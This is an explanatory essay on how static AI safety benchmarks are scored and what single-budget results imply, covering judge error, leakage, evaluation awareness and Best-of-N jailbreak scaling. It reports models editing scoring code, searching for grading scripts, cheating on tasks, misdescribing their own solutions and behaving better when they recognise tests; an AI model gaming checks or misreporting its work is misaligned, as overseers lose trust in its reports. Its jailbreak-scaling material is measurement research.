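# Static safety benchmarks and adaptive evaluation: what a score measured at one budget says about a deployed AI system

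## What is a static safety benchmark, and what budget does it assume?

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how an AI system responds to requests that it should refuse or treat with care. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take a piece of text (a prompt) and produce text in reply. The makers of a benchmark write a list of prompts, set a rule for judging the replies, and combine the judgments into a score that developers can publish and buyers can compare. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 looked only for known kinds of failure, defined in advance, and that 166 used a pass/fail rate as their main or only result.

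A benchmark is static when its items and scoring rules do not change in response to the system under test. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester changes the next attempt based on how the system or its defences responded. Real attackers adapt in this way, but most published scores come from static benchmarks.

### From one request to a score

AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a typical static safety benchmark. MLCommons reserves 12,000 prompts per language for official tests and publishes another 12,000 for practice. The prompts cover 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime, privacy and self-harm. Suppose one of the reserved prompts is a request for help defrauding an elderly relative. The test software sends it to the system, records a single reply and closes the conversation. A judge (the person, program or model that decides whether a reply counts as a failure)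 then uses a written standard to label the reply violating or non-violating.

A panel of language models, some fine-tuned for the task, judges replies in AILuminate. According to *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), MLCommons keeps the panel's make-up secret because a developer who knew it could use the same panel as a filter and score perfectly without being perfectly safe. The panel wrongly marks harmless replies as harmful more often than it passes harmful ones.

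The score is simply the share of violating replies:

S = (violating replies ÷ all replies) × 100%

A system that gives violating replies to 192 of 12,000 prompts scores 1.6%. MLCommons divides this by a reference score, which is the worse of the scores of the two best-scoring small models with relatively open weights (models that anyone can download and run). If the reference score were 2%, the ratio would be 0.8, and any ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns the grade "Good". A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Very Good", 1.5 or more earns "Fair", and 3 or more earns "Poor". Only the top grade, "Excellent", has an absolute threshold, at 0.1% violating replies. "Good" therefore means about as many violations as a good small open model, and the standard will change as such models improve.

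Other benchmarks report similar fractions under other names. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests on which an attack obtains the forbidden behaviour. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The two often don't add up to 100%, because a model can fail to refuse and still produce nothing of use to a criminal. These rates also depend on the judging rule. For one set of prompts that any model should refuse, *RefusalBench* (2026) used a program that scans the first 600 characters of a reply for strong refusal phrases. *FORTRESS* (2025), a benchmark about national security and public safety, has a language model answer a short list of yes/no questions written for each prompt. A reply that opened with an apology and then gave the help could pass under the phrase-matching rule and fail under the other.

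### Why refusals alone are not enough

A program that answered every prompt with "I can't help with that" would have a refusal rate of 100% and an ASR of zero, but it would be useless. AILuminate's formula has no penalty for this, so MLCommons relies on a rule that developers may not tune a system to refuse selectively on the benchmark's topics. Developers who break the rule risk exclusion.

Most other makers include harmless requests in the test and measure over-refusal, the share of these requests that the model refuses. *FORTRESS* pairs each adversarial prompt with a benign counterpart. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) also scores models on both kinds of prompt, and some of its benign prompts contain alarming words. The purpose in both cases is to distinguish a model that has become better at recognising harm from one that has only become more likely to refuse.

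Shared safety benchmarks are fairly recent. Before 2024, researchers who proposed attacks on language models tended to measure them on their own prompts with their own metrics, so results were hard to compare. *HarmBench* (2024) provided a common framework and ran 18 automated attack methods against 33 models. Its judge was a classifier trained to approximate human verdicts, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026). Later in 2024, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues tested 24 models in *HELM Safety* because published safety results were patchy. They used five existing benchmarks that ranged from 100 to 58,492 prompts, including HarmBench and XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that mixes safe and unsafe requests. For GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, they found no published results on any of the five.

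Both works are now too old to rank current models, but a more recent index is also a composite. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026 that combines five evaluations. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the firm's own and checks whether models still refuse when a request uses common adversarial techniques. The index is a weighted mean of the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on harmless ones, with more weight on refusals.

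Suppose refusals of harmful requests count for two thirds of the score and answers to harmless ones count for one third. A program that refuses everything scores (2 × 100 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 67, while a model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores about 92. If only refusals counted, the useless program would score higher, 100 to 90. Choosing the weights means judging which mistake is worse. Artificial Analysis justifies its choice by the harms it tests, which nearly everyone condemns. It left out bias, manipulation and other matters on which people disagree about the right answer.

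### The budget behind the number

All of these scores depend on the budget, which is how much effort the test allowed. The attacker's budget covers the number of attempts at the same goal, the number of turns in a conversation, computation, money and expertise. The system's budget covers the tokens (fragments of words) that the model may use for reasoning, its tool calls, such as web searches, and its retries after an error. The computation that a model uses on a task, as opposed to during its training, is called inference-time compute. Much of it depends on the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated calls and a stopping rule. A single-budget score is a result measured under one fixed set of these limits.

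A good test begins with a threat model, a statement of who might attack and with what access, knowledge and resources. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* assumes "a naive or moderately knowledgeable user with malicious or vulnerable intent", which excludes experts. Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted techniques to one model would get a substantially higher rate of unsafe replies.

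A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards (refusal training, input and output filters, monitors) are meant to prevent. Even a static test can include a little attacker expertise if its maker applies known jailbreak techniques to a fixed list of prompts. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* tested 39 systems this way. Thirty-five received a lower grade than they had for plain requests, six of them by two grades, and none did better than "Good". That grade is a poor guide to the absolute rate of violating replies, because on the benchmark's scale it covers anything from 7.7% to 23.1%.

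Few benchmarks state next to the score how many attempts they allow. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does, labeling its figures for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break within one attempt. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra stood at 1.4% for chemical misuse and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7%. ASR@N, the share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds, is the natural companion to these figures, which correspond to N = 1.

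The number of turns an attacker is allowed can change results substantially. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compared single-turn with multi-turn attacks on 15 models. The attack success rate (ASR) was higher with multi-turn attacks for GPT-5.4 (24.68%, up from 2.74%) and Gemini 3 Pro (73.35%, up from 18.10%), but almost 35 percentage points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in alarming findings, but it is unlikely to have invented a fall that large.

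A little computation can matter as much. In a preliminary study that Ghosh and colleagues report, the company PRISM Eval let a program revise its prompts based on the results, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The other parts of an attacker's budget can be combined into a single amount of money. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the security nonprofit FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

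On the system's side, Cisco found that turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast lowered its multi-turn attack success rate by about 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test. Configuration can also change a system's score without extra reasoning. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) gives results on the 500 public prompts of FORTRESS with and without the system message, a standing instruction that the developer's service adds to every conversation. The model alone had a safety score of 58.4, while the system that included the message scored 67.0.

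| Test | Attempts and turns | Attacker's resources | System's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate Safety v1.0, MLCommons | One prompt, one reply | Naive or moderately knowledgeable user | General-purpose chat system, text only | Share of violating replies, turned into a grade |
| AILuminate Jailbreak v0.5, MLCommons | Fixed list of prompts | Ready-made jailbreak techniques | Chat system | Grade, set against the grade for plain requests |
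| Safety Index, Artificial Analysis | Fixed lists of prompts | Common adversarial techniques in one of five parts | Closed models through their developers' own services, open-weight models without safety classifiers | Weighted mean of refusal and compliance |
| FORTRESS, as run in *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* | 500 fixed prompts | Experts write the prompts beforehand | With and without a system message | Safety score and helpfulness score |
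| Chemical Misuse Safeguards, Gray Swan | One attempt, of one turn or several | Prepared jailbreak attacks | Model with its safeguards | Chance of a break |
| AI Security Leaderboard, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* | No fixed number | Money, which is the thing measured | Model with its safeguards | Cost of a reliable jailbreak |

Most benchmarks in the table assume an attacker budget near the low end of the range. This is sensible for a test that must run on dozens of models, and it is a problem only when someone reads the result as if it held at every budget.

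### Three claims that a score may have to support

People use benchmark scores to support three claims of very different strength: that a new version of a system is worse than the last, that one model is safer than another, and that a system is safe to deploy.

The easiest claim for a static benchmark to support is that a new version of a system is worse than the last, which software engineers call a regression. The items, the judge and the budget stay the same, so many of their faults affect both scores alike, and a marked change in the score suggests that the system has changed. The comparison of Palmyra x6 with and without its system message is of this kind, and the message raised its score by 8.6 points. If an update had lowered the score by 8.6 points instead, the developer would have had good reason to look for the cause, regardless of what a determined attacker might achieve.

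Anyone who calls one model safer than another assumes that the models' order at the tested budget also holds at the budget they care about. In Cisco's tests, Gemini 3 Pro was safer than Nova Lite against single-turn attacks but less safe against multi-turn ones. Gemini's ASR rose from 18.10% to 73.35%. Nova Lite's fell by 34.74 points, so it must have been at least 34.74% in the single-turn test and at most 65.26% in the multi-turn test. A buyer who saw only the single-turn results would have picked Gemini, the less safe model for long conversations.

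Differences in the safeguards around each model also complicate rankings. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developers' own services, with whatever filters those include. It runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated person could do the same. This comparison is fair for someone worried about misuse by strangers, but less suitable for a company that plans to run an open model behind its own filters.

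The claim that a system is safe to deploy needs the most support, and benchmark makers encourage it. Ghosh and colleagues want AILuminate's top-level grade to help non-technical users with questions such as "Should I release this system?", though they also write that no evaluation can guarantee safety. The rate of failures in use depends on how often people make each kind of request, as well as on the failure rates measured on a list of prompts. Yu and colleagues combined the two for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, by multiplying its failure rate on each kind of request by how often that kind appears in real conversations. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful prompts and 2.2% of self-harm prompts, a ratio of about two, but the estimated exposure per query differed about sixfold because hateful requests are more common. This estimate still assumes that each user tries only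 once.

A deployed system faces people who try again, rephrase, pay for better tools or share what worked. Its failure rate therefore depends on the attacker's budget, which has several dimensions, and a static benchmark measures that rate at only one budget. For a fixed method of attack, the result is a lower bound on the failure rate with more attempts, because ASR@N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, cannot fall as N grows. It gives no upper bound on that rate. Two systems that both fail on 1% of requests at the first attempt may fail on 2% and 90% after a thousand attempts. Anyone who relies on such a score needs to know what else, if anything, it implies about the failure rate at other budgets.

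## What can distort a static score even when nobody attacks adaptively?

A static score can be wrong even at the budget the test allowed. Chance error is the easiest to handle. If a system gives violating replies to 1.6% of 12,000 prompts, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 1.8%, and more prompts would narrow it. The score can also be wrong if the prompts represent the wrong harm, the developer has trained on them, the judge mislabels the replies, or the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The confidence interval does not account for these errors, and more prompts of the same kind would not fix them.

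### Do the items stand for the harm?

Validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Developers of a safety benchmark turn an abstract harm, such as hate or manipulation, into a list of prompts, then turn the replies into a score. Either step can weaken the link between the score and actual harm.

To see how benchmark makers deal with this, Yu and colleagues coded their 210 benchmarks by hand, recording which risks each one tests for, how it measures them and how it relates the result to the world outside the test. Most of them, 170, test known failures with prepared prompts. Another 33 search for new instances of familiar risks, for example by mutating prompts automatically. Five address problems that machine-learning researchers have documented well but safety testers rarely examine, such as the loss of accuracy on data unlike the training data. Only two could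 find failures that nobody had foreseen.

The review also found that 143 benchmarks used only isolated, single-turn exchanges. Just 79 based their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Thirty-six distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Yu and colleagues present these counts as indications of a trend, so conclusions shouldn't depend on a difference of five or ten benchmarks. Even so, 36 out of 210 is a small minority, and the other benchmarks may count an insult and a workable plan for an attack as one failure each.

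Even a valid failure rate is only one of the numbers needed to estimate risk, and the others could easily matter more. In a worked example, Yu and colleagues started from HarmBench's finding that GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright requests placed inside known jailbreak templates. They multiplied this rate by the share of such requests in real traffic (about 1%, a stand-in that covers jailbreak attempts of every kind), the share of alleged infringements that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), the yearly queries on a medium-sized platform (3.6 million) and a typical damages award ($31,591), which gave an expected liability of roughly $10,000 a year. With awards at the high end of the historical range, about $2.9 million, the liability would be around a hundred times larger.

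A more direct check compares a benchmark's forecasts with what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models. One set of forecasts came from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the other set, the researchers drew recent conversations at random from ordinary traffic, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply.

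Williams and colleagues then looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The Challenging Prompts gave the right direction of change in 7 of them, about what guessing would achieve, and the replayed traffic did so in 12. Thirteen cases are few, and OpenAI was testing its own method. Still, both tests use inputs fixed in advance, with nobody adapting to the model's replies, so the replay's advantage probably comes from the choice of prompts. Prompts chosen because they once caused trouble are useful for finding rare and severe failures, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, but they are a poor sample of what users type.

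The replay was sometimes wrong too. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for one form of cheating by GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. This seems to have happened mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. Across all 20 categories of misbehaviour, the replay did no better overall than a forecast that nothing would change.

### How much of the score is general capability?

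Some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing*, by Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), measured how common this is. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

They began by giving each model a capability score. For 26 chat models they collected results on 12 ordinary benchmarks of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, then found the weighted sum of the 12 results along which the models differed most:

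capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, and the very small Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by their scores on each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and compared each ranking with the ranking by capability. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree, −1 when one is the reverse of the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and Ren and colleagues treated any correlation below 0.4 as low.

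| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Conversation that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Graduate-level science, used in research on supervising AI | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Discrimination in decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
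| Resisting jailbreak templates written by people | Human Jailbreaks on HarmBench | −0.31 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by a program | TAP on HarmBench | −0.43 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks in the study tracked capability closely, so a developer could raise them by training a larger model without doing any safety work. The jailbreak tests were not among these benchmarks, which matters here because most of the scores discussed so far measure refusals and jailbreaks. With only 26 models, a correlation coefficient between about −0.4 and 0.4 is hard to distinguish from zero, so the jailbreak results rule out a strong positive link but show little more. The WMDP figure follows almost directly from the benchmark's design, because correct answers to questions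 about hazardous knowledge count as unsafe and more capable models know more.

Small design choices can decide which group a benchmark falls into. Some questions in BBQ, a test of social bias, are ambiguous, and the right answer is that the text does not say. Others supply the missing facts, which makes them a reading test, and BBQ includes them for contrast. Scores on the ambiguous questions correlated with capability at −0.37, and scores on the others at 0.77. Yet Ren and colleagues found Google DeepMind reporting scores on the reading test as a safety metric.

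Measures of calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, can be distorted in a similar way. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the calibration error to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence. A model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. But their Brier scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, and lower is better, so the more accurate model looks about five times better calibrated. Across language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that used the calibration error alone.

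An improvement can be real even if it correlates with capability. A model that repeats fewer misconceptions serves its users better, whatever the cause. The complaint is about who gets credit for the improvement and where researchers should spend their time if larger models will solve the problem anyway. The correlations were measured on models from early 2024 and may have changed since. In 2026, Yu and colleagues still count overlap with capability as a threat to validity, but they did not recompute the correlations.

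### Items that leak

Once a benchmark is public, its prompts spread through papers, code repositories and discussions, and developers train new models on text from those places. This contamination lets a model repeat memorised answers on a knowledge test. Training on web text that contains a harmful prompt does not teach a model to refuse it, so the greater danger for a refusal test is that a developer puts the benchmark's prompts, or close paraphrases, into refusal training. The model may then refuse those wordings but still answer the same request in other words.

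MLCommons could measure training to the test by comparing a system's results on its 12,000 public practice prompts with those on its 12,000 private prompts. Suppose a system failed on 1.0% of the public prompts and 1.6% of the private ones. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.15 percentage points, so a gap of 0.6 points would be strong evidence of training to the test, provided that the two sets were equally hard. Few such comparisons have been published for safety benchmarks, so the size of the problem is uncertain.

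There is better evidence of leaks during a test. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that the evaluation company Scale AI caught models using web search to find the answers to benchmark questions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, saw models edit the scoring code or find the answer that the software used to check their work. Keeping items out of the training data is therefore not enough once a model can browse or run code. METR's tests covered software development and AI research, though, so these cases do not show that safety scores are inflated.

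Replacing the items regularly, as some benchmarks do with current material from news sites and forums, makes memorising harder, but it also means that this year's score and last year's come from different tests.

### Mistakes by the judge

A judge can flag a harmless reply, which is a false positive, or pass a harmful one. Suppose that a system truly fails on 2% of prompts, and that the judge flags 2% of harmless replies and misses 25% of harmful ones. Among 10,000 replies, 200 are harmful, and the judge catches 150 of them. It also flags 196 of the 9,800 harmless replies. The benchmark reports 346 failures, or about 3.5%, and more than half of them are false alarms. In general:

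measured rate = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f

where t is the true failure rate, m the share of failures that the judge misses and f the share of harmless replies that it flags.

Because most replies are harmless, f strongly affects the score. With this judge, a system that never failed would score 2%, far above the 0.1% limit for AILuminate's top grade. Halving the true failure rate from 2% to 1% would lower the score only from 3.5% to 2.7%. The judge's two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of about 7.4%. The score is too high below that rate and too low above it, so a true rate of 60% comes out as 46%. This shrinks the measured differences between safe and unsafe systems.

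Anyone who knows f and m can reverse the calculation:

t = (measured rate − f) ÷ (1 − m − f)

In the example, this correction recovers the true rate of 2%. But the result is sensitive to f, the share of harmless replies the judge flags. If f were 1%, the same measured rate would imply a true rate of 3.3%, and if f were 3%, a true rate of 0.6%. To estimate f that closely, benchmark makers need many replies with trustworthy human labels.

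Language-model judges are often checked against few human labels. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark about adolescents' mental health and compared their language-model judge with an expert on 30 items. The two agreed exactly on 77%, but with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The figure also does not carry over to simpler tests, because rating the quality of emotional support is harder than spotting a refusal. The judge and the expert disagreed mainly where the expert inferred a meaning that the words did not state. If one model writes less directly than another, a judge that reads literally will make more mistakes about it, and the same correction will not fit both.

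Human checks can fail too. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the forum author peralice (2026) reports skimming some runs in which an automated judge had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, and at first attributing the flags to bugs in the judge. A closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions and that the flags were correct.

### Models that recognise the test

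Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the reasoning a model writes before its answer mentions a test. This count does not include cases where the model recognizes a test without mentioning it.

Reported rates of evaluation awareness vary widely. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Some of the models it describes searched for the grading script and reasoned about what would satisfy the grader. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. But the news site Forkast reports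 that Apollo Research, the evaluation group Hobbhahn belongs to, found that GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may notice tests less often, or may only mention them less often.

A model's recognition that it is being tested distorts a score only if it changes the model's behaviour, and several experiments suggest that it can. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed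 scoring rule, although it had almost never cheated in most of peralice's purpose-built traps. A benchmark made up only of such traps would have underestimated its tendency to cheat.

A contributor to the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. It reports that when Anthropic suppressed an internal signal that separates tests from ordinary conversation, misaligned behaviour rose moderately, while random changes of the same kind had much smaller effects. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. According to a post in Ivanov's thread, Apollo said it could not properly evaluate Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because of the model's strong evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya, of Apollo and OpenAI, write that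 this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

If models behave better when they recognise a test, a score can improve while behaviour in real use stays the same. Suppose a model fails on 10% of the prompts it takes for real use and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of a benchmark's items, the measured failure rate is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2% = 6.8%. If the next version recognises 80%, the rate drops to 3.6%, although users would see no difference.

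The best evidence against a simple rule of this kind comes from Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They studied long tasks in which an AI agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six of their models did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation shifted results substantially, and a correct purpose shifted them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

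This may also explain why peralice's added line worked. It told the model not only that it was being tested but also that the benchmark measured "agent behaviour", which hints at the test's purpose. The difference could equally lie in the models, since peralice found the effect in Fable 5.2 and hardly at all in its predecessor. Recognising a test does not push scores in one known direction, so nobody can correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

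Developers have begun to treat this as a limit on what static tests can establish. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) assigns static evaluations to known risks and adds adversarial audits, as well as monitoring during training and deployment. More realistic test items also help. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, models showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as in actual use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

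### What a larger budget would change

Allowing more attempts, more turns or more computation fixes none of these errors. If a prompt represents the wrong harm, running it a thousand times only measures that harm more precisely. Spending money on better items or on experts to check the judge can help, but this improves the measuring instrument and does not change the attacker's or the system's budget.

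Adaptive testing reduces contamination more than the other distortions, because the tester keeps writing new prompts. But a developer may still have trained the model against the published methods the tester uses. Validity is just as much of a problem, since an adaptive tester also starts from a list of forbidden goals that someone had to choose. Capability can also distort the score in a new way, because if a program writes the attacks, a more capable program may succeed more often against an unchanged system.

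Adaptive testing could well increase the distortion from evaluation awareness, because a long series of odd and escalating requests looks little like ordinary use. It almost certainly increases the distortion from judge error. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 64% chance of flagging at least one of 50 harmless replies. If the tester stops at the first flagged reply and records a success, many of the recorded jailbreaks will be the judge's mistakes. An attack program that uses the judge's verdicts to choose its next prompt can make this worse by steering towards replies that the judge wrongly flags.

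## Why does the failure rate at one attempt say little about a thousand attempts?

A score at one attempt barely constrains the failure rate at a thousand attempts, even if the prompts are well chosen and the judge never errs. Suppose an attack on one harmful request has the same chance p of succeeding on each attempt, regardless of earlier results. The chance that N attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000.

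A benchmark contains many requests, and some are easier to break than others. ASR@N, the success rate within N attempts, is therefore an average over requests:

ASR@N = average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)^N]

where pᵢ is the chance of success on request i. When N is 1, this is simply the average of the pᵢ, and it does not depend on how widely the chances vary. For larger N it does.

Two systems tested on the same 100 requests can both have a 1% failure rate at one attempt and still differ widely after 1,000 attempts per request. If every request has a 1% chance of succeeding at each attempt on the first system, nearly all of them will succeed at least once. If one request always succeeds on the second system and the other 99 never do, its failure rate stays at 1%. Real systems fall somewhere between. For a given one-attempt score, the attacker does best when all requests are equally likely to succeed,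 because extra attempts add little on requests that already succeed easily. A one-attempt score of 1% is therefore compatible with anything from 1% to 99.996% at 1,000 attempts. Gray Swan's figure of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse leaves a similarly wide range.

Even within one model, the spread of success rates across prompts can change while the average stays the same. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In an experiment with 100 harmful prompts, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) reports that temperature hardly affected the average one-attempt success rate, except at the highest settings, but greatly changed how success rates were distributed across prompts. That distribution affects how often an attacker succeeds by retrying, and the average alone doesn't show it.

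### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, showed how large the effect can be. They sent each of 159 HarmBench requests up to 10,000 times, with small random changes that left the text readable, and stopped when a reply was judged harmful. A language model judged the replies first, and people reviewed every reply it flagged.

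Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful reply to one of the 159 plain requests (0.6%) when each was tried once. The attack raised this rate to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no harmful replies to the plain requests, but it failed on 50% of them within 10,000 altered versions of each.

Repetition accounts for only part of the rise, because the random changes also make failures more likely. When Hughes and colleagues resent the text requests unchanged 500 times at ordinary temperature, the strongest models from three developers failed less often than they did with the changes, by a factor of 3.5 to 22. At temperature zero, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time, resending an unchanged request raised the failure rate by almost nothing.

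Two other findings support the view that requests differ in their chance of success per attempt. A text prompt that had worked once worked again only about 30% of the time, so most successes came from luck rather than from finding a reliable weakness. The requests that took the most attempts on one model also tended to take the most on others, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so some requests are harder to break than others.

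The success rates followed a fairly regular curve:

−log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b)

This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in N shrinks the left-hand side by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at the end of the run, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The predictions were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and they were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest success rates.

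### Why the average falls slowly when each request falls fast

The power law seems odd at first because the chance of surviving N attempts at any single request shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than any power law. At p = 1%, it halves every 69 attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using the jailbreaking data and a set of mathematics problems. Each request and problem followed its own exponential, but the averages followed power laws.

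The easy requests break first. Ten attempts break most requests that have a 30% chance of breaking on each attempt, and a thousand break most of those with a 1% chance, so the remaining requests are harder and harder. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b appears exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), where p is a request's chance of breaking on one attempt. If many requests have a chance close to zero, b is small and the success rate climbs slowly.

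This also explains why Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was an exception and broke faster than it would under any power law. All 159 requests had succeeded within the budget, so there were no nearly unbreakable requests to slow the curve.

### Forecasting a thousand attempts from a hundred

If the spread of chances determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread from a small number of attempts and calculate the rest. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, built such a method and named it SABER. It describes the chances with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The average chance, and so the one-attempt score, is α ÷ (α + β). The share of requests that survive N attempts is

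1 − ASR@N = Γ(α+β) Γ(β+N) ÷ [Γ(β) Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N this simplifies to a constant times N^(−α).

If each request's chance of failure on one attempt follows either Beta(0.1, 9.9) or Beta(1, 99), the average chance is 1%. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), half of the requests have a chance below about 1 in 16,000, and a few requests with much higher chances account for most of the average. Under Beta(1, 99), the median chance is 0.7%.

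| Chances across requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 7% | 22% | 37% | 50% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Exactly 1% for every request | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A larger α means faster growth. Making ten times as many attempts leaves 79% of the surviving requests unbroken when α is 0.1, but only 10% when α is 1. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in one sentence, which must be a mistake because it contradicts their own formula.

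To estimate α and β, a tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes and finds the parameters under which those counts are most probable. The forecast then starts from the success rate already measured at n. Dividing the large-N law at N by the same law at n cancels the constant, which leaves the anchored estimator:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n ÷ N)^α

If an attack has broken 63% of requests after 100 attempts and α is 0.16, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.37 × 0.1^0.16, or about 74%.

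The obvious alternative is to put each request's observed success rate, p, into 1 − (1 − p)^N to estimate the chance that it breaks within N attempts. A request that survived 100 attempts then gets p = 0 and is predicted never to break, although its true success rate may just be too low to have produced a success in 100 attempts. A request that broke once gets p = 1% and is almost certain to break within 1,000. The predicted share of requests broken within 1,000 attempts is therefore almost the same as the share broken within 100.

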